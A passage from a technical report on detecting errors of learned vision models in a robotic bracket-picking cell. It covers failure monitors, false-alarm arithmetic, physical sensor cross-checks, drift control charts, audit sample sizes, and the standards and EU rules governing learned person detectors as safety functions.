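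| Cartoons | 13.2 | 14.3 | 19.3 |
| Tattoos | 9.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Average of the six unusual sets | 29.1 | 32.8 | 34.2 |

The paper's conclusion claims 85% person recall on both ordinary images and new visual domains, but the table supports this only for ordinary photographs. On the unusual sets, average recall was 34.2%, so YOLOv8 missed about two of every three people in the images that KGFP accepted. Even on the bad-weather set, which is closest to a real camera's conditions, it missed more than a quarter. Most of these misses occurred because YOLOv8 handles such images poorly, but a monitor is supposed to reject those images.

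The cosine score contributes little to the large gain on ordinary photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that KGFP was trained on examples of failure, whereas the nearest-neighbour rule had only safe images. When they replaced the cosine score with an ordinary classifier, person recall fell by 0.8 points, to 83.7%. A classifier using only DINO's embedding reached 69.1%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on both models' features with failure labels.

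None of the test images came from a factory, and the labels would need to change for the bracket cell. If a detector misses 3% of brackets independently, it finds all 40 in a full bin only about 30% of the time. KGFP would have to classify the other 70% of images as unsafe, although the robot needs only one good bracket. A plant would do better to label whether the result for the chosen bracket was right. DINO also may not help distinguish left brackets from right ones, because its training treats a photograph and its mirror image as the same picture, and the two brackets differ only by mirror symmetry.

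KGFP must run two large networks for every image, which adds a delay that Zimmermann and colleagues leave for future work. The delay matters less in the bracket cell, where each pick takes 6 seconds, than in a car.

### Why most alarms would be false

As with the monitors for control models, most alarms would be false because mistakes are rare. The share of alarms that are right depends on three numbers: the share of mistakes it catches (r), the share of good picks it wrongly flags (f), and the share of picks that are mistakes (p):

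share of alarms that are right = r × p / [r × p + f × (1 − p)]

Suppose a monitor in the bracket cell catches 80% of mistakes and wrongly flags 5% of good picks. Each day it would flag about 15 of the 19 mistakes and 479 of the 9,581 good picks, so only 3% of its alarms would be correct.

If the robot waited 30 seconds after each alarm while someone checked the image, the cell would stand still for over four hours a day. More likely, people would stop examining alarms because nearly all of them are false, a problem known as alarm fatigue. An operator who clears every alarm without looking also clears the 15 that matter.

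A real monitor may perform worse than these invented rates. To catch 80% of the scans with missed objects, the monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues also had to flag 50% of the good scans. At that rate, the bracket cell would have about 4,800 false alarms a day. Busy roads are harder to monitor than a bin under fixed lamps, so the figure may not apply to the cell.

False alarms also tend to persist. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) notes that quality engineers in factory inspection know which flagged images are false alarms, but existing systems give them no way to put that knowledge into the model. In regulated manufacturing, a correction can take weeks to months. A plant can at least collect labels for a better monitor by saving each operator's verdict with the image.

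### Stricter thresholds, new images and costly errors

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then catches fewer mistakes. To catch 80% of mistakes with half of its alarms correct, the monitor could flag only about 0.16% of good picks, or 15 a day. The road monitor flagged 24% of good scans, even with a threshold so strict that it caught only half of the error scans. A threshold for a rate as low as 0.16% is also hard to set, because a test with 1,000 good picks would produce only one or two false alarms. The plant would need at least a full day of picks with checked results.

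The cell can also respond to an alarm without an operator by taking another image before the robot moves. At 0.85 seconds per image, 494 alarms would take about 7 minutes a day. If the second image triggered false alarms independently of the first, only about 24 good picks a day would be flagged twice and need an operator. The number would be higher if the same flaw, such as a scratch on a bracket, triggered both alarms.

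A second image helps only if it differs from the first, because with the same camera and lamp the model will probably repeat its mistake. *Towards a Modular Bin-picking Framework for Handling Object Pose Uncertainties* (2026) describes a system that takes a second image from a viewpoint chosen in advance for its view into the bin. It builds on an earlier system that estimated how uncertain each part's rotation was and grasped only parts with an unambiguous pose. The bracket robot could likewise leave a doubtful bracket in the bin and pick another, which has almost no downside until only doubtful brackets remain.

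The packing robot in *OPA-Pack* (2025) detects a failed pick from the vacuum pressure in its suction cup, then scans the scene again and retries. A software monitor would trigger the new scan before the pick.

Finally, a plant can limit monitoring to the most expensive errors. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) distinguishes these from minor errors for warehouse robots. If an item stays undamaged in its container, the robot can try again, but a dropped or damaged item can be very expensive. In the bracket cell, a phantom object wastes one 6-second cycle, while a wrong-hand bracket spoils an assembly.

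Targeting fewer kinds of mistakes does not by itself make the monitor's alarms more accurate. If the monitor targets only wrong-hand brackets, which account for 6 of the 19 daily mistakes, and still flags 5% of good picks, it raises about 5 useful alarms and 479 false ones, so only 1% of its alarms are correct. The plant also has to monitor fewer picks. In bins with one kind of bracket, it can already detect a wrong class from the production order, so it only needs to run the monitor on mixed bins.

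The time needed to respond to an alarm matters as much as the share of alarms that are right. With the original monitor, the cell handles about 32 alarms for every mistake it catches. If an operator spends 30 seconds on each alarm, catching one mistake takes 16 minutes of work, which may cost more than reworking the assembly. If the robot automatically takes a new image instead, catching one mistake takes 27 seconds of robot time, provided that the new image corrects the result.

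None of these monitors for detectors ran on a working production line. The warehouse system came closest, with about 17,000 pick attempts in a week of real operation. Its researchers estimate it could reduce mispicks by 38% compared with their earlier method. But it predicts whether a suction grasp will succeed, and a grasp can succeed even when the robot picks up the wrong part.

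## Physical cross-checks and statistical tracking

A software monitor usually works from the same image the model got wrong. A scale or a sensor in the fixture measures the bracket itself, so it can reveal an error even when the image looks ordinary. Some mistakes pass every check on a single pick, and a plant can look for them only through their effects on counts and averages over many picks.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that a successful command acknowledgment does not show that the task was done. In its example, a laboratory robot's arm moves normally but the balance reading does not change, which suggests that the robot transferred nothing. In the bracket cell, the task is done when a bracket of the correct hand sits the right way round in its nest, and no signal in the handshake measures that.

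### What each check can reveal

Many cells already check whether the gripper holds a part. With a suction gripper, the air pressure falls when a part seals the cup. *Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* (2020) describes a competition robot that counted a pick as successful if the pressure fell below −55 kPa. With one of its finger grippers, the robot lifted the fingers out of the bin, tried to close them again, and checked whether anything kept them apart. Another gripper's flexible materials and imprecise 3D-printed components made its width reading unreliable, so the team moved it in front of a red surface and used a camera to see whether it held a part.

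These checks come after the gripper has closed, and sometimes only after the lift. *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026) tested a vision-only robot hand, which succeeded in 14 of 25 trials. The robot often could not detect a poor grasp until the lift failed, and then it repeated the same sequence. With contact feedback, it could reject a poor grasp before lifting.

Contact force is harder to interpret because correct work produces it too. *CoTacWAM* (2026) notes that a part meets resistance both when it slides into a socket and when it presses against the surrounding panel. Its detector therefore uses the recent history of force and motion and confirms a failure only if the failure score stays above a threshold for some time. In the bracket cell, a rise in force while the bracket is still 4 mm above its seat would suggest that something is in the way.

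Weighing an item can reveal a wrong classification if the classes differ in weight. Team NimbRo's 2016 warehouse robot sometimes picked up wrongly identified items, which corrupted its record of item locations and caused further errors. According to *Fast Object Learning and Dual-arm Coordination for Cluttered Stowing, Picking, and Packing* (2018), the team's next robot weighed each item and accepted it only if the weight was within 5 g or 10% of the expected value.

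*Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) describes a warehouse robot that also required its camera and scale to agree. If they disagreed, the software looked for another item in the container with the measured weight. If several items matched, the robot held the item in front of a second camera. In a test lasting just over seven hours, 241 of 863 grasp attempts failed, and people had to correct 10 of those failures. One cause was a wrong item that weighed the same as the right one. Left-hand and right-hand brackets always weigh the same, so a scale can't tell them apart.

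A scale under the bin can reveal brackets that the model misses. If each bracket weighs 180 g and the bin weighs 540 g more than it does when empty, three brackets are still inside, even if the model returns an empty list.

The most direct way to catch a wrong-hand bracket is to change the fixture. In the example cell, the pins in each nest fit holes that left-hand and right-hand brackets share. An engineer could add a pin where only the correct bracket, loaded the right way round, has a hole. A wrong-hand or reversed bracket would rest on the pin, and a sensor at the seat would not switch. This check doesn't depend on light or on a model, but it stops working if the pin breaks.

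The table shows how these checks apply to the example cell, assuming that the gripper closes 3 seconds after the image is taken and the bracket reaches its nest after 5 seconds.

| Check | Missed object | Phantom object | Wrong class | Wrong pose | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper width or vacuum | No | Yes | No | If the gripper misses the bracket or holds it at an unusual place | 3 seconds |
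| Contact force | If the gripper hits the unlisted bracket | If the gripper hits the bin | No | If the bracket or gripper hits something | 2 to 5 seconds |
| Scale under the bin | Yes, when the list is empty | Yes, because the weight does not fall | No | If the gripper picks up nothing or two brackets | 4 seconds, or at the end of the bin |
| Second camera facing the gripper | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the error is visible | 4 seconds |
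| Part-presence sensor in the nest | No | Yes | No | If the bracket sits too far from the sensor | 5 seconds |
| Extra pin and seat sensor | No | Yes, because the seat stays empty | Yes | Yes, if the bracket cannot seat | 5 seconds |
| Inspection at the assembly station | No | No | Yes | Yes | About an hour |

Missed objects are hard to catch because most of these checks examine a bracket the robot has already picked up. The extra pin cuts the delay in detecting wrong-hand brackets from an hour to 5 seconds, so the cell can stop before it makes another 600 picks. The second camera is also promising because it photographs one bracket against a plain background. Morrison and colleagues found that their vision model was more accurate with fewer items in view.

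### Why two checks can miss the same mistake

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of wrong results. If their misses are independent, both miss the same mistake in 10% × 10% = 1% of cases. If some misses have a shared cause, such as dirt or poor lighting, a simple estimate is:

joint miss rate = b × m + [(1 − b) × m]²

Here m is the share of mistakes that each check misses, and b is the fraction of those misses that come from the shared cause. With m = 0.10 and b = 0.20, both checks miss about 2.6% of mistakes, 2% from the shared cause and 0.64% from independent misses. In the bracket cell, a wrong result would then pass both checks about once every two days, instead of once every five days if the checks were independent.

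Most of the 2.6% comes from the shared cause, so improving each check separately has a limited effect. Replacing one of two cameras with a pin may help more, because a dirty lens doesn't affect a pin.

According to *Physical AI*, several estimates can also agree and still be wrong if they are based on the same incorrect calibration. For example, if someone knocked the bracket cell's main camera out of position and a technician later aligned the second camera to positions measured by the first, both cameras would confirm the same wrong pose.

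Timing is another possible cause. The system in *OPA-Pack* ran the camera and the robot arm in separate software threads, and poor coordination between them could make the camera record a scene too early. Its software detected such errors and scanned again. Without that step, two checks that used the early image would both rely on outdated information.

### Measured results with several sensors

In *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation*, Fakhruldeen, Nambiar and colleagues (2025) tested combining checks from several sensors on a robot arm that screwed caps onto vials and inserted racks into holders. A separate model for each sensor predicted whether a step had succeeded, and a weighted vote combined the predictions. They ran 50 trials per step, about half with deliberate errors.

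| Step | Accuracy of each sensor | Accuracy of the combined check |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the cap | Camera 88%, force 96%, touch 82% | 94% |
| Tightening the cap | Force 94%, touch 76% | 100% |
| Aligning the rack | Camera 95%, depth 80% | 95% |
| Inserting the rack | Force 94%, camera 90% | 91% |

Fakhruldeen and colleagues report that combining sensors by vote improved capping by 11.7% over the average of the individual sensors. The combined check beat the best single sensor in only one of the four steps. The differences are too small for 50 trials to show that the vote made the other steps worse. Still, the results suggest that a plant should compare a combined check with its best sensor before paying for the others.

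Several models also did worse on the robot than on their test data. For placing the cap, the camera model fell from 98.8% to 88%, and for tightening it, the touch model fell from 98.3% to 76%. Neither force model for capping lost more than 5 points. Three of 25 complete capping runs failed. Two of those failures were silent because the software classified an unsealed vial as sealed, even though the system was built to detect failures with several sensors.

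Sound can add information that a camera lacks. Inceoglu, Aksoy and Sariel (2023), in *Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures*, recorded a robot performing five kinds of task, including pouring, stacking and placing objects. The robot failed in 173 of the 324 recordings. The researchers trained a network on 70% of the recordings and tested it on 20%. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.77 with colour and depth images, 0.66 with sound alone, and 0.87 with all three.

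The test set had only about 65 recordings, and the result depended on which images the researchers sampled from each one. Over 50 random samples, the scores averaged 0.81 with sound and 0.73 without it. Sound also caused errors, as in a longer demonstration where the network reported a failure after two containers touched during a successful placement. A factory would add background noise, and a wrong-hand bracket would probably make the same sound in its nest as a correct one.

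### How detection and recovery raise task success

Detecting a failure is most useful if the robot can then correct it. *Physical AI* gives a formula for a task with several stages:

task success = product over all stages of [p + (1 − p) × d × r]

For each stage, p is the chance of success at the first attempt, d is the chance of detecting a failure, and r is the chance that one recovery attempt succeeds after detection. Without recovery, a task with 50 stages and p = 0.98 succeeds 36% of the time. With d = 0.9 and r = 0.8, each stage succeeds 99.44% of the time, and the whole task succeeds about 76% of the time. Raising p to 0.99 without recovery would raise the task's success rate to 61%.

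The survey presents these figures as an illustration, not as measurements. The formula assumes that stages fail independently and that recovery leaves no hidden damage, and it ignores recovery time. A shared calibration error would break the first assumption because it could affect all 50 stages at once.

A bracket pick is a single stage with p = 0.998. With the same values for d and r, the 19 wrong results a day would fall to about 5. The cell would detect but fail to correct about 3.5 of these, and the other two would still be silent. Better recovery would reduce only the detected errors, while better detection would also reduce the silent ones.

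### Tracking changes over many cycles

A plant has to record the same values for every pick to find changes that no single check reveals. Useful values are the confidence score, empty results, retries and later rejects. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends logging each defect's class, location and confidence in the factory's production software, and investigating any sudden change in the share of material that the model flags.

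A control chart shows whether such a value has changed by more than chance would explain. One common type uses an exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, which *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) credits to Roberts (1959). The formula is:

z(t) = w × x(t) + (1 − w) × z(t − 1)

Here x(t) is the newest value, z(t − 1) is the previous average, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. A small w gives more influence to older values. After the first few values, the upper limit of the chart settles at:

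upper limit = normal mean + L × standard deviation × √[w / (2 − w)]

L is often 3. A larger L gives fewer false alarms but detects changes later.

Suppose the bracket cell normally has 12 retries an hour, with a standard deviation of 3.4. With w = 0.2 and L = 3, the limit is 15.4. If the next hour has 17 retries, the average rises from 12 to 0.2 × 17 + 0.8 × 12 = 13, which triggers no alarm. If retries stay at 17 an hour, the average passes the limit in the sixth hour. A chart of individual hourly counts would have a limit of about 22, so a steady 17 retries an hour would never trigger an alarm.

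The moving average should reveal a slow drift sooner than the hourly count. If dirt on the lens raises the retry rate by one per hour each working day, the moving average should pass its limit on the fourth day and the hourly count on the eleventh, although chance could trigger either alarm sooner.

A rare, isolated error has almost no effect on the chart. The assembly station rejects at most about 1.2 brackets an hour on average, so the limit for rejects would be about 2.3. One extra reject raises the moving average by only 0.2. The chart can show that the error rate has increased, but it can't identify the 19 wrong picks on a normal day.

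*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) applied such a chart to a classifier's errors, with a way to control the false-alarm rate. The method requires knowing which results were wrong, and in the bracket cell that information is available only once parts are rejected.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of continuous monitoring and warns that even detectors with a low nominal false alarm rate can raise frequent alerts. If the bracket cell tests four signals every hour, it runs 64 tests a day. A false alarm rate of 5% per test would produce about three false alarms a day. A rate of 0.135%, which is usual for a one-sided limit of three standard deviations, would produce one every 12 days.

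A plant has to update its reference values as materials and products change. But if the software recalculates the normal retry rate every week from the previous week's data, a slow drift becomes part of the reference and never triggers an alarm. The plant can avoid this by also comparing new data with the values from the day the cell went into operation.

### Drift detection on industrial images

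Mascha (2023), in *VMLC*, describes a control chart for a camera system that inspects laser welds on a production line at Osram. The system uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images, which rebuilds an image less accurately if it is unlike the training images. The software averages the difference between original and rebuilt images over 50 images and raises an alarm if the average is more than three standard deviations above normal. In the bracket cell, 50 images would take 5 minutes.

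Mascha used half of about 14,700 weld images for the test. The test gradually shifted and rotated the images by random amounts to imitate a camera moving out of position. Each repair removed the distortion completely. Balanced accuracy again gives good and defective welds equal weight.

| Response to drift | Repairs | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 0 | 63.5% |
| Repairs at fixed intervals | 4 | 84.9% |
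| Control chart on the autoencoder's error | 4 | 96.2% |
| Control chart on the classifier's confidence | 14 | 96.2% |
| Repair after every batch | 147 | 96.5% |
| No drift | None needed | 97.1% |

The chart based on confidence scores was just as accurate but called for more than three times as many repairs. A repair can stop the line, and operators may lose trust in a system that keeps requesting unnecessary ones.

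Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection on Image Data in Manufacturing*, studied camera faults in a car maker's press shop. Using 6,131 photographs of normal and defective parts, they simulated six camera faults: two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, underexposure and overexposure. A statistical test compared the new images with the training images and reported drift if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

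One version of the test needed only the classifier's confidence scores, which a plant could easily log. It reliably detected all six faults with at least 600 images, but smaller samples sometimes missed one, especially overexposure. The bracket cell would take an hour to collect 600 images, so the test would reveal a problem no sooner than the assembly station. It could still detect a lighting fault that had not yet caused any rejects.

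Like other checks for unfamiliar images, the test can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, and Jin and colleagues leave that distinction to future work. They tested for false alarms with one comparison with unchanged images, and no method reported drift. An hourly test at the 5% significance level would still raise a false alarm in the bracket cell on most days.

Both studies used artificial faults, which can be more severe than real ones. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) tested industrial anomaly detectors on both kinds. Under simulated noise, blur, shadows and colour changes, one method's AUROC for whole images fell from 91.6% to 74.4%. On a different collection with real changes in lighting, background and camera angle, the same method's AUROC fell only from 71.9% to 70.3%. Smaller changes reduce performance less but are also harder for a drift test to detect.

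*Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) notes that existing datasets simulate abrupt changes, whereas a product's appearance in a factory shifts gradually. A detector that flags a sudden camera fault within an hour may therefore take much longer to flag an ageing lamp.

### What a manual audit can show

A plant can also have a person check a random sample of placed brackets. If one pick in 500 is wrong, a person who checks 50 a day will find the first error after about ten days on average. By then, about 190 wrong picks will have passed through the cell. There is also a 5% chance that the checks find nothing for 30 days, and about 580 wrong picks would pass through in that time.

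An audit without errors proves less than it may seem to. If the true error rate is p, the chance of checking n random picks and finding no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2%, this chance has to be at most 5% when p = 0.002:

0.998ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.998) ≈ 1,500

At 50 picks a day, reaching 1,500 picks takes 30 days. In a smaller example from *Physical AI*, 20 successes without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 14%.

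If the audit finds one error, the plant needs about 2,400 checked picks in total to support the same claim. Even a cell with half the assumed error rate has only a 22% chance of passing 1,500 checks without an error. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same throughout and that the person recognises every wrong bracket.

Small audits are much better at finding large changes than slight changes. If a failing lamp raises the error rate to 10%, a random sample of 50 picks contains five errors on average, and the chance of finding none is about 0.5%. The sample has to come from the period when the lamp is failing, so ten checks at each of five times of day would cover more conditions than 50 checks in the morning.

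The plant could find more errors by checking doubtful picks, such as those with low confidence scores or from a badly lit corner of the bin. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) addresses cases where only a few results can be checked. One of its control charts tracks the largest errors in each sample, so that the overall average doesn't hide a problem in one region. A sample of doubtful picks can't give the cell's overall error rate directly, because it contains more difficult picks than normal production. To find more errors and still estimate the overall rate, the plant could check 25 doubtful picks and 25 random ones each day, but the 1,500 random checks would then take 60 days.

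## When the missed object is a person

Audits, control charts and confidence scores are not enough to protect people. They may catch a wrong bracket an hour after the robot loads it, when a worker can still rework the assembly, but an injury can't be undone. Robot cells therefore rely on safety functions, which are functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as stopping the robot when someone enters its area. A safety function normally has its own sensors, controller and wiring, separate from the production vision system.

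### How a cell detects people

A fence surrounds the robot in the example cell, and a worker goes in through an opening about twice an hour for tasks such as freeing a jammed bracket. A light curtain guards the opening. One post sends a row of infrared beams to another, and if anything blocks a beam, the curtain switches off its two output signals. A safety controller monitors both signals and stops the robot when they switch off. This controller runs separately from the ordinary PLC program, so the robot stops even if the bracket model is returning wrong results.

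Someone who has walked through a light curtain no longer blocks its beams, so many cells also have a laser scanner, which sweeps a beam just above the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Safety-rated cameras can monitor a whole volume of space and stop the robot if something appears in a part that should be empty.

A conventional device such as a light curtain doesn't have to recognise a person, so it reacts to a worker in unusual clothing just as it does to a cardboard box. A learned person detector stops the robot only if it classifies part of the image as a person, so the robot may not stop for a worker kneeling behind a bin.

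Some cells have no fence and use speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the robot as a person approaches. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work near people, gives a formula for the minimum distance. In simplified form, it is:

minimum distance = person's movement + robot's movement before braking + braking distance + allowance for reach + position uncertainty

Suppose the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot needs another 0.4 seconds to stop from 1 m/s. At the usual assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person covers 0.80 m in those 0.5 seconds. The robot moves 0.10 m before it brakes and 0.20 m while braking. Adding 0.85 m for an outstretched arm and 0.10 m for uncertainty gives a minimum distance of 2.05 m.

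The uncertainty term covers only errors in the position of a person the sensor has detected. If a learned model supplied the positions and missed a worker 1 m away, the software would have no distance to compare with 2.05 m, and the robot would continue at full speed.

### What safety diagnostics detect

Safety devices test themselves during operation. A light curtain's outputs carry a voltage only while the beams are clear, so a broken wire stops the robot just as a person in the opening would. An output stuck at "on" is more dangerous because the robot would keep running when someone entered. To detect this, the device switches each output off for a fraction of a millisecond, too briefly to stop the robot, and checks that the voltage drops.

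The table shows what would happen to such tests if a learned detector controlled the outputs and missed a person.

| Fault | Sign that the diagnostics look for | When a working model misses a person |
|---|---|---|
| Broken wire | The voltage drops to zero | The voltage stays on |
| Stuck output | The voltage stays on during the test pulse | The voltage drops during the pulse, as it should |
| Disagreeing channels | One output is on and the other is off | Both outputs are on |
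| Memory error | The checksum of the stored weights has changed | The checksum is correct |
| Stalled program | A regular signal to a timer stops | The signal arrives on time |
| Processor error | Two processors get different results from one image | Both get "no person" |

Every test passes because every component works. Duplicating the hardware doesn't help, because two processors running the same model on the same image make the same mistake. Two different models might disagree, but darkness or glare could mislead both, as with the bracket models.

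### Faults and functional insufficiencies

The car industry has separate standards for these two problems. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when the system has no fault. The standard's term for their cause is "functional insufficiency", which can lie in the specification or in the system's performance.

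ISO 21448 distinguishes insufficiencies of specification from insufficiencies of performance. If engineers specified only standing adults for a person detector, a missed kneeling technician would result from an insufficiency of specification. The model would have an insufficiency of performance if the specification included kneeling people but the model missed them in poor light. The standard applies only to road vehicles, but this distinction also fits a robot cell, and the standard is a useful source of scenarios for a failure map.

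A fault usually affects one device, and a technician can repair it, but an insufficiency is present in every copy of the model from the first day. If 100 cells use the same detector and it misses kneeling workers, a kneeling worker could be in danger in any of them, and replacing the camera would not fix the problem.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires protective devices to stop moving parts, or prevent them from starting, when a component fails. The devices must also prevent people from reaching the parts while they are moving. A detector that misses a person can violate the second requirement while meeting the first, so passing every diagnostic test is not enough to show that the device complies.

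### How a missed person compares with performance level d

ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, grades safety functions from performance level a to performance level e, the most reliable. Each level has a range for the average frequency of dangerous failures. For level d, which is common for robot safety functions, the range is from one dangerous failure per 10 million hours of operation to just under one per million hours.

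Suppose a learned detector misses one entry in 1,000, and a worker enters the cell twice an hour:

2 entries per hour × 0.001 = 0.002 missed entries per hour

This rate is 2,000 times the upper limit for level d. The cell runs 16 hours a day, so the detector would miss someone about once a month. One miss in 1,000 is an assumption, but the general-purpose detector that Zimmermann and colleagues tested missed over a third of the people in everyday photographs.

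The performance level's failure rate covers component failures that could disable the safety function, whereas the detector's rate covers wrong results from working components. Similarly, a light curtain's rating doesn't account for a person already standing behind it. The hourly failure rate in ISO 13849-1 also excludes design errors, which the standard addresses through requirements for development and testing.

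If a stuck output goes unnoticed, every later entry is unprotected until someone repairs the device, while a missed detection may affect only one entry. Neither event necessarily causes an injury, because the robot may be standing still or working at the other end of the cell. The factor of 2,000 therefore gives a sense of scale but can't be converted into a number of injuries.

Taking several images as the worker approaches may not help much. Successive images are nearly identical, so the model will probably repeat its mistake, as it would with a second image of the same bracket.

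To stay below one missed entry per million hours, the detector could miss at most one entry in two million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about six million entries without a miss, by the same calculation as for the bracket audit. At 32 entries a day, one cell would take more than 500 years. A manufacturer could pool data from 1,000 cells and finish in about six months, but it would have to show that the people, lighting and layouts were similar enough across the cells.

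### The death in Goseong and the search for similar cases

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The man, who was in his 40s, worked for a robotics company and had come to check the robot, which lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. Its arm pressed him against a conveyor belt.

The first reports blamed a recognition error. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* and Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* both cited police as saying the robot had identified the man as a box.

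The police soon gave a different account. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of the investigations department says the machine simply moves boxes and was not an advanced, AI-powered robot. Another officer, speaking anonymously, said security footage showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot. He said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". According to Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, the police thought early evidence pointed more to human error than to a problem with the machine.

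If the later account is right, the sensor correctly detected a box. The danger was that the robot could move while a person was within its reach. The reports don't say whether the cell had a light curtain or a scanner, or whether someone had switched one off for the inspection. The police were still looking into technical defects at the time, and the outcome doesn't appear to be public.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which does not apply in South Korea, covers similar situations. If a machine has to run with a protective device disabled, its operating mode must prevent people from triggering dangerous movements through the machine's sensors, even by accident. A manufacturer that can't meet this and the related conditions together has to provide other protection.

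Other accidents also had causes unrelated to learned models. A robotic packing arm in West Yorkshire crushed a man in 2017 when he tried to clean a sensor. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Company owner jailed and firm fined £700,000 after death of employee* reports that the line had come with safety fencing and an automatic shut-off, but that people had deliberately disabled or bypassed its safety systems within weeks of installation. Asia Business Daily reports that in another South Korean case, a colleague accidentally started a robot while a woman was cleaning it.

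South Korea recorded 355 deaths and injuries from industrial robots between 2011 and 2020, including 29 deaths. In 53% of cases, the robot caught or trapped the person, and in 34% it struck them. The published figures don't show how many of these robots used a camera or a learned model.

No public investigation appears to have traced a factory injury to a learned model that missed a person. This is weak evidence that such models are safe, because few plants are likely to rely on them to protect people, and accident records may not identify the software.

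In the best-known similar case, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. In the terms used for the bracket cell, this was closer to a wrong class than to a missed object.

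### Current robot standards and EU law

ISO published a new edition of its main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the complete cell. The new edition describes safety functions in more detail than the 2011 edition and includes rules for shared workspaces that were previously in ISO/TS 15066. It has no separate procedure for approving a learned person detector.

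ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, sorts uses of AI by their possible effect on a safety function. A learned detector that decides whether the robot stops has a direct effect, whereas a bracket model that can't influence the safety controller has none. The report offers only guidance. A planned follow-up with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was in preparation in 2025.

In the EU, legal requirements are being introduced in stages:

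| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment to the AI Act, known as the AI omnibus, takes effect |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for new AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation to apply |

The Machinery Regulation places safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" in its strictest category. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, manufacturers must have a third party assess products in this category. The third party is a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to do these assessments.

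The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Most models stop learning before they go into operation, so it is unclear whether the term applies to them. Intertek (2025) argues that it probably does, because their behaviour still comes from training. Intertek is a testing company and could gain business from this broad interpretation.

The answer may make little practical difference at first. Even if a model with fixed weights is not self-evolving, a camera that uses it to detect people belongs to another listed category, protective devices that detect the presence of persons. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) explain that manufacturers can certify such products themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are those the European Commission has officially listed for this purpose, and in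 April 2026 it was still preparing its first list under the new Regulation. Without a suitable standard, the manufacturer needs a notified body whether or not the model counts as self-evolving.

The Regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for one year. If a detector missed a worker, the record could show that it had returned "no person". To find out why, an investigator would also need the image, which the Regulation doesn't specifically mention. It allows these records to be used only to show an authority that the machine complies.

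Under the European Union's AI omnibus, most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. These rules cover matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

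From January 2027 until then, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply without those additions. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects humans as an example and notes that the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them. How well this works will depend on what the Commission writes. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the move because AI now performs safety-critical functions whose failure could kill or seriously injure workers.

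Manufacturers and trade unions also disagree about timing. In a *Joint industry position*, several industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the third-party assessment of AI safety functions by at least 24 months. That delay would begin only once the official guide to the Regulation had settled the topic, according to a paper by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which opposes the request. The omnibus did not postpone the assessment.

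The guide, which will not be legally binding, was still incomplete in November 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Machinery Expert Group endorsed the first four chapters on 5 November, but the editors had not yet fully approved the draft on AI-supported safety functions. Manufacturers could therefore face mandatory assessment from January without official guidance on which models the requirement covers.

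The bracket model doesn't need this kind of assessment as long as it has no part in protecting people. It would need one if the plant removed the light curtain and used the production camera to detect workers as well.

The United States has no federal rules specific to AI in workplace safety. According to National Law Review, existing rules on machine guarding apply, and AI tools can supplement the required physical guards but not replace them. The employer remains responsible even if a vendor supplied the detector.

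### Arguments for and against learned safety functions

The main argument for learned models is that conventional devices can't distinguish people from other objects. Suppose driverless carts bring 15 bins an hour through the light curtain in the example cell. If the robot stops for 20 seconds each time, the cell loses five minutes an hour.

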